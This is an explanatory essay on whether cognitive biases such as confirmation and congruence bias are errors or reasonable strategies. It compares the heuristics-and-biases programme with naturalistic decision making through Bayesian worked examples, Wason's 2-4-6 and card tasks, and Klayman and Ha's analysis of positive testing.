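# Are cognitive biases reasonable strategies? The heuristics-and-biases programme and its naturalistic critics

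## What is the dispute about?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a normative standard, a rule for deciding whether an answer is right, usually taken from logic, probability theory or decision theory. Psychologists have described dozens of these biases since the 1960s. Many researchers count them as errors. Others reply that many are sensible ways of coping with limited knowledge or time, and that experimenters sometimes use the wrong standard or misapply the right one. Much of the argument concerns confirmation bias, which is seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief already held. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed evidence of it in many forms.

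A doctor sees a patient with a fever and a cough, and within a couple of minutes she settles on pneumonia. She orders a blood test for inflammation, which should come back raised if she is right, and it does. Then the chest X-ray comes back clear, which she would not expect with pneumonia. She decides that the patient has come in too early for the infection to show on the X-ray, and she keeps to her diagnosis.

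Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases programme, begun by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, infer people's heuristics from their systematic errors. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for judging or choosing that uses only part of the available information. These researchers would find two mistakes in the doctor's reasoning. Inflammation rises in many illnesses besides pneumonia, so the blood test could give the doctor little information. Experimenters call it congruence bias when someone values a test merely because their favoured hypothesis predicts a positive result. Her treatment of the X-ray looks like biased interpretation, which means seeing new evidence as more favourable to one's belief than it would otherwise have seemed.

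Marvin Cohen, a decision researcher who worked on aids for military intelligence analysts, offered a kinder description of such behaviour. A clear X-ray counts against pneumonia only if the illness is far enough along to show. The doctor does not know whether it is, so she has made an assumption that she can revise later. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied fire commanders and army officers, would want to know how many chests she has examined and how many patients are waiting. If she has examined many chests and has many patients waiting, quickly recognising a familiar pattern may serve her better than formally weighing the evidence.

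### Bayes' rule

Anyone who calls the doctor mistaken needs a standard, and the usual one is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that connects belief in a hypothesis before and after a piece of evidence. Its simplest form uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients like this one have pneumonia. That is the base rate, how common something is in the relevant population before anyone examines the particular case, and it gives starting odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Suppose the blood test comes back raised in 90% of patients with pneumonia and in 75% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, the odds rise to 1.8, and the probability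 of pneumonia goes from 60% to about 64%. Now suppose that the X-ray is clear in 20% of patients with pneumonia and in 80% of those without. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, the odds fall to 0.45, and the probability drops to about 31%. (The second step treats the two results as independent once one knows whether the patient has pneumonia.)

Diagnosticity is how well a piece of evidence separates hypotheses, measured by how far its likelihood ratio is from 1. The blood test has very little of it and the X-ray has a good deal. The doctor welcomed the blood test result and explained away the X-ray, but on these figures she should now think her diagnosis is more likely wrong than right.

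### Two research traditions

The heuristics-and-biases programme grew out of doubts about expert judgement. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, which Kahneman and Klein wrote in 2009 to find out how far they disagreed, traces the programme to a 1954 monograph by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman read the monograph a year later, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He was confident that he could tell who would do well, but reports from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing. In 1969 he and Tversky ran their first study, in which they asked methodologists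 and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various experiments needed. These experts' intuitions broke statistical rules they certainly knew.

This went against the mood of the time. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, a history by a psychologist who fought in the dispute and admits as much, recalls a 1967 review of 110 articles whose authors judged the laws of statistics to be a good first approximation to how people draw inferences. (Gigerenzer leads a separate school, ecological rationality, which judges a heuristic by how well it works in a given environment.)

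Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, gave the programme its lasting shape. They wrote that heuristics are in general "quite useful, but sometimes they lead to severe and systematic errors", and compared them to judging distance by sight. People rely partly on how sharp an object looks, which mostly works because distant things look less sharp. But the same rule makes things seem farther away than they are in haze, and nearer in very clear air. The pattern of mistakes reveals the rule, and Tversky and Kahneman hoped to find the rules behind judgements of probability by the same method.

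One of these is the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles the class. Tversky and Kahneman gave subjects short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some subjects were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. A given sketch is equally strong evidence in both conditions, so by Bayes' rule the odds that it describes an engineer should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, times as high in the first condition as in the second. The two groups gave essentially the same answers. Even when a sketch was written to carry no information about either profession, both groups put the probability at 50%, whereas subjects given no sketch correctly answered 70% or 30%. So people could use the base rate when it was all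 they had, but largely ignored it when they also had a description, even an uninformative one.

Naturalistic decision making, the tradition that studies how experienced people decide in real settings, began by looking at experts who performed well. In the mid-1980s Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting crews. They expected that commanders with no time for a full analysis would compare just two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one, which was enough. Klein (2008) explains in *Naturalistic Decision Making* why he and others set formal standards aside. Laboratory work had by then made it fairly clear that people did not decide by listing options, attaching probabilities and utilities to them and working out the best, but it had revealed much less about how they did decide. Also, training courses and software based on the formal standards had neither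 improved decisions nor become popular with their intended users.

The armed forces paid for much of this research. The US Army Research Institute began a programme on decision making in 1985, and the Navy took an interest after 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. In September 1989 the Army institute sponsored a three-day workshop in Dayton, Ohio, for more than 30 researchers who studied decisions in fields including medicine, weather forecasting, nuclear power plants and military operations. The workshop led to the book *Decision Making in Action*, by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), which introduced the new tradition to a wider audience. The tradition grew partly out of the Vincennes mistake, so it would be unfair to say that it only celebrates experts.

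### Cohen's thesis and Klein's

Cohen's argument rests on different grounds from Klein's, though the two are easy to confuse because Cohen went to Dayton and wrote three chapters of the book.

The 1989 paper *Decision Making "Biases" and Support for Assumption-Based Higher-Order Reasoning* (Cohen 2013, the year it went online) concludes that in many cases biases reflect, at least implicitly, "reasonable assumption-based strategies for extending knowledge of a domain". Assumption-based reasoning means filling a gap in knowledge with a belief that one treats as true and withdraws if it leads to trouble. The doctor assumes that her patient came in early. But applying the 20% figure for clear X-rays in pneumonia to this patient also requires assuming that the illness has had the usual time to develop, and she has no direct knowledge of that either.

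Cohen limited which assumptions could serve as an excuse. They must stay within what a person firmly believes, and they must be dropped when they conflict with new evidence or with other lines of reasoning. The words "at least implicitly" cause a difficulty, though, because an experimenter who sees only the final diagnosis cannot tell a doctor who assumed that the illness was at an early stage from one who never considered the X-ray.

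In *Strategies of Decision Making*, an article for army officers, Klein (1989) describes a five-hour planning exercise in which his team counted 27 decisions, about 20 of which took less than a minute each. Nobody could have listed and scored every option at that pace. Experienced officers instead recognised the kind of situation they were in and what is normally done about it. Klein recommended this approach for experienced people under time pressure in changing conditions. He thought formal analysis more helpful for novices, for abstract data and for choices that someone must justify to others, and he warned against letting inexperienced people "shoot from the hip". The same worry appears in the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), which asks readers to check whether something about a situation is new, in which case their past experience may not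 apply.

Cohen granted that speed matters, citing Klein. But he argued that even people who always stopped to consider how new evidence bears on their beliefs would have to decide when it is strong enough to make them abandon a belief. In his view, neither logic nor probability theory settles that. If the doctor were in her first week on the ward and had the whole afternoon free, Klein's defence would no longer cover her, but Cohen's still might, provided that she would drop her assumption if a second X-ray two days later were also clear.

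### When people and models disagree

In one of his chapters for the 1993 book, Cohen sorted decision research into three paradigms. They differ most clearly in how researchers respond when people's behaviour does not fit a formal model.

Formal-empiricist researchers, who dominated the field until the late 1960s, changed the model when people's choices didn't fit it. Under an old rule, people should choose the option with the highest expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. A lottery ticket with a 1 in 10,000 chance of $1,000 is worth 10 cents by this rule. People who buy insurance break the rule, since they generally pay more in premiums than they can expect to get back. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli revised the rule rather than conclude that these people were foolish. He replaced money in the formula with utility, a measure of how much the money matters to the person, and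 buying insurance made sense once he assumed that each further dollar adds less utility.

Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases programme, which Cohen labels rationalist, fault the behaviour rather than the model when the two conflict. His example is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1980. A cab is in a hit-and-run accident at night in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says that the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. Bayes' rule puts the probability that the cab was Blue at (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20), or 41%. Most subjects said something close to 80%, and the experimenters concluded that these subjects had neglected the base rate.

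As Cohen describes the approach, a naturalistic researcher first asks whether the model suits the person and the task. In the cab problem, whether an answer counts as a mistake depends on what the experimenters assume their subjects believe, for instance that the share of Blue cabs is just as relevant once there is a witness as it was before. Cohen wanted a normative standard to fit people's goals, knowledge and mental capacity as well as its own axioms. He still accepted that people can make mistakes, writing that not everything natural is good and that mistakes might turn out to be worse in real settings than in the laboratory.

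Cohen was a party to the dispute when he drew up this classification, and the 1974 paper does not fit it well. In their closing discussion, Tversky and Kahneman deny that internal consistency is enough to make a judgement rational. A gambler who thinks tails more likely after every run of heads can hold a consistent set of probabilities, yet these clash with the gambler's own belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. Tversky and Kahneman wanted people to fit their probabilities to everything else they believe, and they conceded that no simple formal procedure can check whether someone has done so. Cohen would say that the doctor is doing just this when she reconsiders what a clear X-ray means in a patient who fell ill yesterday. The two sides are therefore closer on principle than their labels suggest, but they disagree much more about how often people who look biased are really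 reasoning in this way.

### Outcome, process and consistency

Calling a judgement biased can mean that it turned out badly, that the person reached it by poor reasoning, or that it is inconsistent with the person's other judgements. Cohen accused the rationalists of shifting between these meanings: they show that people's answers are inconsistent, then infer that the thinking behind them is flawed and, at least by implication, that it leads to bad results, although neither conclusion necessarily follows.

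Results are a poor guide to the quality of a decision. Cohen mentions the Israeli general who ordered a Libyan airliner shot down. The plane proved not to be on a hostile mission, but the general may still have decided reasonably, given what he knew, how hard he had tried to learn more and how much harm a terrorist attack would have done. A mistaken judgement can also turn out well, as when the doctor is wrong about pneumonia but the antibiotic she prescribes happens to cure what the patient does have.

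Consistency does not guarantee good thinking either. Suppose the doctor believes that a clear X-ray is nearly as common in early pneumonia as in patients without pneumonia. By Bayes' rule, a clear X-ray should then barely change her confidence. But if she finds some such reason every time a result goes against her, her method of diagnosis is bad, even if her probabilities are consistent each time. A rule of thumb, on the other hand, can give contradictory answers in a few unusual cases and still be worth keeping because it saves effort in all the others.

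Cohen's 1989 thesis is mainly a reply to the charge of inconsistency. Klein's argument is about process and outcome, specifically whether recognition gives experienced people a workable decision in the time they have. An experiment with a computed right answer therefore tests the claim of Cohen's opponents quite directly but may have little bearing on Klein's. Nor does a crew's success in putting out a fire show whether the commander's probabilities were consistent.

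The two traditions measure performance against different standards. As Kahneman and Klein point out, naturalistic researchers compare professionals with the most successful people in their field, while heuristics-and-biases researchers prefer to compare them with a formula that makes the best use of the available information. An experienced clinician can easily outperform novices and still do worse than the formula, so each side can cite the same clinician as evidence for its view.

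## What is congruence bias, and how was it shown?

The psychologist Jonathan Baron attributes congruence bias to what he calls the congruence heuristic. People think of a result they would expect if their hypothesis were true, then look for it without considering what other hypotheses predict, as the doctor did with her blood test. The classic demonstration uses only numbers, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the results.

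### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, tested 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time. He told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind, and that the rule concerned a relation between the numbers rather than their size. The student had to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each. After each set, Wason said whether it fitted. He asked students to use as few sets as they could, and to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the announced rule was wrong, he told them so, and they continued until they found the right one, gave up or reached 45 minutes. The students kept a written record of their sets and his answers, so poor memory can't explain the results.

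The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". The starting example suggests narrower rules, such as numbers going up in twos. Any set that goes up in twos also fits the real rule, so a student who tried only such sets would never hear "no".

One first-year student, aged 19, began with 8 10 12, then tried 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. All four fitted, and she announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time. Told that this was wrong, she tried 2 6 10 and 1 50 99, and announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two. After 3 10 17 and 0 3 6, she announced that the gaps between neighbouring numbers were equal, which is almost the same rule reworded. She then tried 12 8 4, which did not fit, and announced that the rule was to keep adding the same number. Finally, she tried 1 4 9 and got the answer after 17 minutes.

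Only six of the 29 students announced the right rule on their first attempt. Another 22 began with a wrong rule, and one never announced a rule. Of the 22, ten were right on their second attempt, three made no further announcement and nine announced at least one more wrong rule.

The six students whose first rule was right had tried eight sets on average before announcing it, against fewer than four for the 22 who were wrong. They also tried a higher proportion of sets that conflicted with their own ideas. Wason compared each set with the reasons the student had written down so far, and the ratio of conflicting sets to agreeing sets averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. Fifteen of the 22 announced their first rule without having tried any set that conflicted with their ideas. For 18 of the 22, the rule they announced included the reason they had given for their first set.

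Testing 8 10 12 cannot distinguish "going up in twos" from "increasing order". The answer is certain to be "yes" under either rule, so the likelihood ratio described in the previous section is 1. Testing 1 2 3 would distinguish them in one try, because the two rules predict opposite answers. But 8 10 12 can eliminate other rules. The numbers 2, 4, 6 are also the first three multiples of 2, and they add up to 12. Students in the experiment announced rules based on each of these patterns, and a "yes" to 8 10 12 rules out both. How informative a set is depends on which other rules it might eliminate, and someone relying on the congruence heuristic doesn't consider them.

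Hearing "no" more often would not necessarily have shown the students that their guesses were wrong. The set 6 4 2 gets a "no", but "going up in twos" predicts that answer. To refute this rule, a student needed a set that did not go up in twos but still got a "yes".

### Other explanations of the students' behaviour

Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults test their beliefs of their own accord when a problem doesn't look scientific. He considered whether students had announced a rule just to get away, but thought this unlikely because they seemed keen and were surprised to be wrong. He also considered whether they had supposed that 2, 4, 6 could fit only one rule, as in number-series puzzles, which are supposed to have one correct continuation. He allowed that this could account for the 13 students who made only one wrong announcement, but it couldn't account for the nine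 who made more, since by then they knew that other rules were possible.

The ten who recovered at once behaved much as Cohen's thesis would predict. They had assumed that the obvious pattern was the intended one, and they dropped the assumption when the experimenter told them they were wrong. But none of their own tests had been likely to reveal the mistake, and Wason pointed out that in real life there is no authority to announce that an inference is wrong.

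He also considered that the nine might have known how to refute a rule but found it easier to announce it and get a straight answer. He thought this rather unlikely, because refuting a rule isn't difficult. It seems more likely given that his instructions asked for as few sets as possible, and that a student who announced a wrong rule lost only time and perhaps felt some embarrassment.

Some of what students did after announcing a wrong rule is harder to excuse. In 16 of 31 cases, the next set a student tried still fitted the rule that the experimenter had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing it was a new one. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people assume that a failed spell was mispronounced.

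*Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, a later article on rule discovery, reports that subsequent studies generally supported his analysis, as most people failed to consider other hypotheses and looked for more examples of their favourite. It adds that people can solve the problem without trying to refute a rule. The 19-year-old, for example, tried 1 4 9 as her last set because she now suspected that any three numbers in order would do, a broader rule she had not thought of before. She got the "yes" she expected. That answer would also have ruled out equal gaps if she had not already been told that this rule was wrong.

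### Direct and indirect tests

Suppose that one of two buttons opens a door, the other does nothing, and you think the left one works. Pressing the left button is a direct test of your hypothesis. It is also called a positive test, meaning a test of a case where the property in question should be found if the favoured hypothesis is true. Pressing the right button is an indirect test. If the door stays shut, the left button must open it. Either test settles the matter, so you lose nothing by preferring the direct one.

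Now suppose nobody has told you how many buttons work, and your hypothesis is that only the left one does. If you press it, the door will open whether or not the right button works too, so you have to press the right button to find out. Similarly, the students who kept going up in twos could not find out whether other sequences also fit the rule.

Preferring positive tests is therefore not an error in itself, and Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha later argued that it usually serves people well. To demonstrate congruence bias, an experimenter has to show that someone valued a test more than it was worth, which requires a way to calculate its worth.

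### The value of information

Decision theory supplies one. The value of information is the expected gain from a test, which is zero if no possible result would change what one does. In symbols:

V = Σ P(r) × max E(U | a, r) − max E(U | a)

Here r is a possible result of the test, P(r) is its probability, a is a possible action, and E(U | a, r) is the average utility to expect from action a after result r. The sum runs over all possible results, and "max" means choosing the best action available. The part before the minus sign is the utility a person can expect if they wait for the result and then do whatever looks best, and the part after it is what they can expect if they act at once. V is never negative, because one can always ignore a result, but a test is worth doing only if V exceeds its cost.

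The doctor's two tests illustrate this. For simplicity, we can assume that acting on the right diagnosis is worth 1 and acting on the wrong one is worth 0, whichever illness the patient has. On the earlier figures, treating for pneumonia straight away is worth 0.60. If the doctor instead treats for pneumonia after a raised blood test and for something else after a normal one, she will be right about 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 25% of the others. That strategy is worth 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.64, so the blood test is worth the difference, 0.04.

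If she acted on the X-ray, she would be right about 80% of patients with pneumonia and 80% of those without it, so the X-ray is worth 0.20, five times as much as the blood test. But someone using the congruence heuristic would choose the blood test, because a patient with pneumonia has a 90% chance of a raised result and only an 80% chance of a shadow on the X-ray.

A test's value also differs from its diagnosticity. Suppose the doctor had started out 80% sure of pneumonia. A normal blood test would then have lowered her confidence to about 62%, so it would still have been evidence. But she would have treated for pneumonia after either result, so the test would have had no value.

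### The experiments by Baron, Beattie and Hershey

Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, compared people's own valuations of questions with values calculated in this way. As Cohen describes the design, subjects read a description of an event, a favoured hypothesis that would explain it, and some questions that might show whether the hypothesis was correct. The experimenters obtained the assessments the formula needs and computed a normative value for each question, which depended on the chance that the answer would justify giving up the favoured hypothesis. Subjects also rated the questions directly.

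In their ratings, subjects consistently preferred questions that, according to the formula, had little or no chance of changing their minds. They were drawn to questions that would probably be answered "yes" if the favoured hypothesis was true.

This is better evidence of congruence bias than the number task provides. In the number task, a student who had never thought of "increasing order" could not see what was wrong with 8 10 12, and may have been short of ideas rather than bad at judging tests. Here the experimenters supplied the questions, and subjects only had to rate how useful each one was. But a mismatch between the ratings and the computed values does not by itself show which is wrong, and Cohen replied that the computed values might be too low.

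### A test that cannot change the treatment

The title of the paper by Baron and colleagues also includes "information" and "certainty", after "congruence". Information bias is the tendency to seek information that cannot affect what one does. The usual example is one of their problems about imaginary diseases. A patient's symptoms and history suggest globoma, with a probability of about 80%. If she doesn't have globoma, she has either popitis or flapemia. Each disease has its own treatment, which does nothing for the other two. A test called the ET scan is always positive if she has popitis, always negative if she has flapemia, and equally likely to be either if she has globoma. Subjects had to say whether they would do the scan if they could do no other test, and why. Many said they would, even if it were costly.

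Imagine 100 such patients, and suppose that popitis and flapemia are equally common:

| | Positive scan | Negative scan | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globoma | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Popitis | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Flapemia | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Of the 50 patients with a positive scan, 40 (80%) have globoma, and the same is true of the 50 with a negative scan. The doctor should treat for globoma with or without the scan, whatever its result, so the value of the scan is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0.

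The problem does not say how the remaining 20% divides between the other two diseases, but the split does not affect the answer. At one extreme, all 20 of the other patients have popitis. Then 60 patients have a positive scan and 40 of them, or 67%, have globoma, as does everyone with a negative scan. Globoma is therefore the most likely disease whatever the scan shows. A positive scan would change the treatment only if popitis were more than half as common as globoma, and it can be at most a quarter as common.

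Congruence cannot explain the appeal of this scan, because globoma, the favoured hypothesis, produces a positive result only half the time. The scan does distinguish popitis from flapemia perfectly, and people may want that information even though the doctor won't act on it. It also offers certainty, the third item in the title, because a positive result rules out flapemia and a negative one rules out popitis. Someone who prefers tests that can settle a question might like the scan for that reason, even if they don't generally want useless facts.

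### Did subjects accept the problem as given?

The answer of zero is correct for the problem as the experimenters meant it. A person who says "do the scan" may have a somewhat different problem in mind, and small additions to the problem can make the scan worth having.

Subjects may have doubted the figure of 80%, since symptoms and a history can mislead and the problem gives it only as "about" 80%. But only severe doubt would justify the scan. If the other two diseases are equally likely, the scan is worthless as long as globoma has a probability above 50%. Below that it becomes useful. For example, if globoma had a probability of 40% and the others 30% each, a positive scan would make popitis 60% likely, and the scan would be worth 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

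The calculation treats all three diseases as equally serious, and the subjects are easier to defend if they aren't. Suppose someone imagined that popitis and flapemia were deadly, so that curing either did five times as much good as curing globoma. Before the scan, treating for globoma would be worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and treating for popitis 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A positive scan doubles the chance of popitis to 20%, which makes treating for it worth 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, so the doctor should switch to that treatment. Likewise, the doctor should treat for flapemia after a negative scan. On these assumptions the scan is again worth 0.2, although it doesn't change the probability of globoma.

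Subjects may also have assumed that the doctor would try a second treatment if the first one failed, as doctors often do. The scan would then be useful for the 20 patients in 100 who do not have globoma, because without it the doctor would pick the wrong second treatment for half of them. Sparing those ten patients a useless course of treatment might well justify a cheap scan.

None of this proves that subjects reasoned so carefully. Many may simply have felt that more information is better. But a bare "yes, do the scan" is consistent with both explanations, and we could distinguish them only by knowing the subjects' reasons.

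### When people see both percentages

In other experiments people had all the figures in front of them. *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, McKenzie's review of the field, describes a task that Skov and Sherman devised in 1986. Equal numbers of two kinds of creature, Gloms and Fizos, live on an imaginary planet. Subjects see what percentage of each kind has various features, and choose which feature to ask a creature about to find out which kind it is. The table below shows four of the features. The last column gives the value of each question by the formula above, if identifying the creature correctly is worth 1.

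| Feature | Gloms | Fizos | Chance of Glom after "yes" | Chance of Glom after "no" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurgles a lot | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Wears hula hoops | 10% | 50% | 17% | 64% | 0.20 |
| Exhales fire | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% | 0.20 |
| Plays the harmonica | 72% | 68% | 51% | 47% | 0.02 |

Congruence bias in its crudest form would draw someone who thinks the creature is a Glom to ask about the harmonica, since 72% of Gloms play it. The experiments largely contradicted this. McKenzie reports that diagnosticity strongly influenced which questions people chose. They probably didn't calculate diagnosticity in full, which would mean finding a likelihood ratio for each answer and weighting it by how often that answer comes up. He suggests that they may have looked at the difference between the two percentages. When the two kinds of creature are equally common, this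 is an excellent shortcut, because a question's value under the formula used here is exactly half that difference.

When testing whether the creature was a Glom, people also preferred to ask about gurgling rather than hula hoops, because a Glom would probably answer "yes". And they preferred asking about gurgling to asking about exhaling fire, because 90% is closer to certainty than 50%. Both preferences resemble what Baron and colleagues found, but they do no harm here because the three questions are equally valuable.

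These results do not overturn the earlier ones. Most studies of this kind have given the rival hypotheses equal starting chances, which means that any difference between the two percentages gives a question some value. Such studies cannot show whether people would choose a worthless test. Baron and colleagues were among the few who studied hypotheses with unequal chances, where a test can be informative but useless for deciding what to do.

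The table also makes the comparison easier by putting the second percentage right next to the first. In an experiment that Michael Doherty and three colleagues published in 1979, subjects had to ask for the second figure. They had two hypotheses and two pieces of evidence, and could learn any two of the four probabilities linking them. Suppose a patient with a rash and a fever has either disease A or disease B. Someone who asks how common rashes are in each disease can work out a likelihood ratio, but someone who asks how common rashes are in A and how common fevers are in A cannot. Subjects strongly tended to ask for the second kind of pair, which is useless for choosing between the hypotheses.

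Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996) later reported five more experiments, with 567 university students, in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*. In two of them, the students chose information to test a hypothesis. In the other three, they knew the hypothesis was true and chose information to convince someone else of it. The same two facts about disease A would not help them convince a listener who suspects disease B. One of the main conclusions concerned tasks that, like the planet task, are highly structured by the environment.

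The wording of a question can supply some of that structure. Baron and colleagues found that people were more likely to consider the alternative when a question mentioned both hypotheses instead of just one. The doctor might have thought differently about her blood test if someone had asked her whether the patient had pneumonia or bronchitis, rather than just whether it was pneumonia.

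## When does testing the favoured hypothesis work well?

Most of Wason's students tried number sets that fitted their own guess, and he took this as a failure to look for evidence against it. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) replied that looking for evidence against a hypothesis can mean either testing cases where one expects a "no" or testing the cases most likely to prove one wrong. A student who believed the rule was "going up in twos" would do the first by trying 2 4 7. In Wason's task these are the same cases, but often they are not, and then someone who prefers positive tests (cases where they expect a "yes") may find their mistakes sooner than someone who avoids such tests.

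Unlike Cohen's and Klein's defences, this one depends only on how the hypothesis relates to the facts, not on what the person assumes or how experienced they are.

### Counting the exceptions

Suppose 1,000 people attend a conference dinner and 100 of them fall ill. The caterer's hypothesis is that everyone who ate the oysters fell ill and nobody else did. In fact, 100 people ate oysters and 60 of them fell ill, so the hypothesis has two groups of exceptions: 40 people who ate oysters and stayed well, and 40 who fell ill without eating any.

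The caterer knows none of this and has to phone the guests one by one. Phoning an oyster eater is a positive test, and it has a 40 in 100 chance of finding an exception. Phoning one of the other 900 guests has a 40 in 900 chance, or about 4%. The positive test is nine times as likely to show her that she is wrong.

Let H be the cases that fit the hypothesis (the oyster eaters) and T the cases that really have the property (the ill). A positive test exposes an error with probability P(not T | H), the chance that a case in H is not in T. A negative test exposes one with probability P(T | not H). If H and T are the same size, each must contain the same number of exceptions, because each consists of the 60 shared cases plus its own remainder. The two tests then differ only in how many cases the caterer has to search through:

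P(not T | H) = P(T | not H) × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the share of all cases that fall in H, 0.1 in the example. Positive tests do better whenever p is below a half, and their advantage grows as the property gets rarer. If 1% of the guests had eaten oysters and 1% had fallen ill, the factor would be 99 instead of 9.

When the sizes differ, the formula gains a term:

P(not T | H) = 1 − P(T)/P(H) + P(T | not H) × (1 − P(H)) / P(H)

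Positive tests still work better when a hypothesis covers too many cases, provided that it covers no more than half of all cases. When it covers too few, the better test depends on how many of the cases it covers are correct. Suppose that 50 guests ate oysters and 45 of them were among the 100 who fell ill. Phoning an oyster eater (a positive test) would find an exception 10% of the time, and phoning another guest (a negative test) about 6% of the time. If 48 of the 50 fell ill, the rates would be 4% and 5.5%, and the caterer would do slightly better to phone guests who had not eaten oysters.

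Klayman and Ha thought that most hypotheses outside the laboratory concern something uncommon and predict it in roughly the right number of cases. Schizophrenia, for instance, affects less than 1% of people, and nobody would take seriously a theory that predicted it in a third of them. They also suggested that people choose to explain the less common outcome. If 80% of a population had a disease, researchers would ask what made the other 20% immune. The assumption of rarity can fail, as it did in one of their own examples, an astrophysicist with a hypothesis about which stars have planets. They took such stars to be a minority, but astronomers have since found that planets are very common. An astrophysicist testing the same kind of hypothesis today might do better to look at stars that should have none if the hypothesis is right.

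### Why the 2-4-6 task is different

Three different numbers can be arranged in six orders, only one of which is increasing, so about a sixth of all number sets fit Wason's rule. The rule is therefore a minority phenomenon, like the illness at the dinner. But sets "going up in twos" make up only a tiny part of that sixth. Because they all fit the rule, P(not T | H) is zero, and no number of positive tests can show that the hypothesis is wrong.

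The caterer would be in the same position if all the seafood had gone off. Suppose that 100 people ate seafood and fell ill, and that 20 of them had oysters. Every oyster eater she phoned would report being ill, and she would grow more confident that the oysters were to blame. Of the other 980 guests, 80 also fell ill, so if she ran a negative test by phoning one of them at random, she would have about an 8% chance of discovering her mistake.

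Wason gave his task this structure to show the danger of looking only for agreement. Klayman and Ha describe the opposite case. If Wason's rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student's hypothesis of "going up in twos" would have been too broad, and only positive tests such as 1 3 5 could have refuted it. Someone trying to discover a rule usually can't tell which case they are in.

### Known cases, unreliable evidence and costs

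The caterer could also start with the guests who fell ill and ask what they ate. Of these 100 guests, 40 had eaten no oysters, whereas only 40 of the 900 healthy guests had eaten any. Klayman and Ha count this as positive testing too, because it examines cases that have the property, in this case illness. Phoning oyster eaters shows whether oysters were enough to make people ill, and phoning the ill shows whether anyone could fall ill without them.

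So far a single exception has been enough to refute a hypothesis. Most real hypotheses have exceptions even when they are the best available, so Klayman and Ha also worked out how far a test should be expected to change someone's confidence. For a positive test,

expected change = 2 × P(best) × (z − e)

where P(best) is the person's confidence that the hypothesis is the best one available, z is the chance they give to the prediction failing, and e is the chance that it would fail even if the hypothesis were the best. Suppose these are 50%, 30% and 10%. A failed prediction would lower confidence from 50% to about 17%, and a successful one would raise it to about 64%. Failures have the larger effect but come up less often, and each result contributes 0.1 to the expected change of 0.2. A "yes" can therefore teach as much on average as a "no", provided that a "no" was a real possibility. If exceptions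 to the best hypothesis are equally common on both sides, the earlier advice about which cases to test stays the same.

Which mistake does more harm can matter more than any of this. A personnel director usually worries more about hiring someone incompetent than about missing someone good, and checking on the people hired is a positive test that finds the incompetent ones. With a dangerous infectious disease, missing a case is worse, so doctors have reason to recheck people they have declared healthy. Sometimes negative tests are hardly possible. A university can see how its admitted students do, but to find out whether it wrongly rejected others, it would have to admit some of them. Its selection rule may therefore become too strict without anyone noticing. Klayman and Ha point out that if few applicants could succeed and the university admits about the right number, mistakes will at least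 make up a larger share of its acceptances than of its rejections.

### The card selection task

Wason published another puzzle in 1966. Four cards on a table show A, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards would you have to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other?

Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the logical answer is A and 7. In an early tally, just 4% of subjects gave that answer, while 46% chose A and 2, and 33% chose A alone. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, pooled 34 versions of the task with 845 subjects. On average, 89% turned the card corresponding to the A, 62% the 2, 25% the 7 and 16% the K.

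Klayman and Ha recognised the positive test strategy in the choice of the A and the 2. The rule predicts an even number on the A card, and the 2 card is already known to have one. But the rule doesn't claim that only vowels go with even numbers, so turning over the 2 can't refute it, even if there is a consonant on the other side. Turning over the 7 could refute the rule, because a vowel behind it would be an exception, but people who choose only the A and the 2 miss that test.

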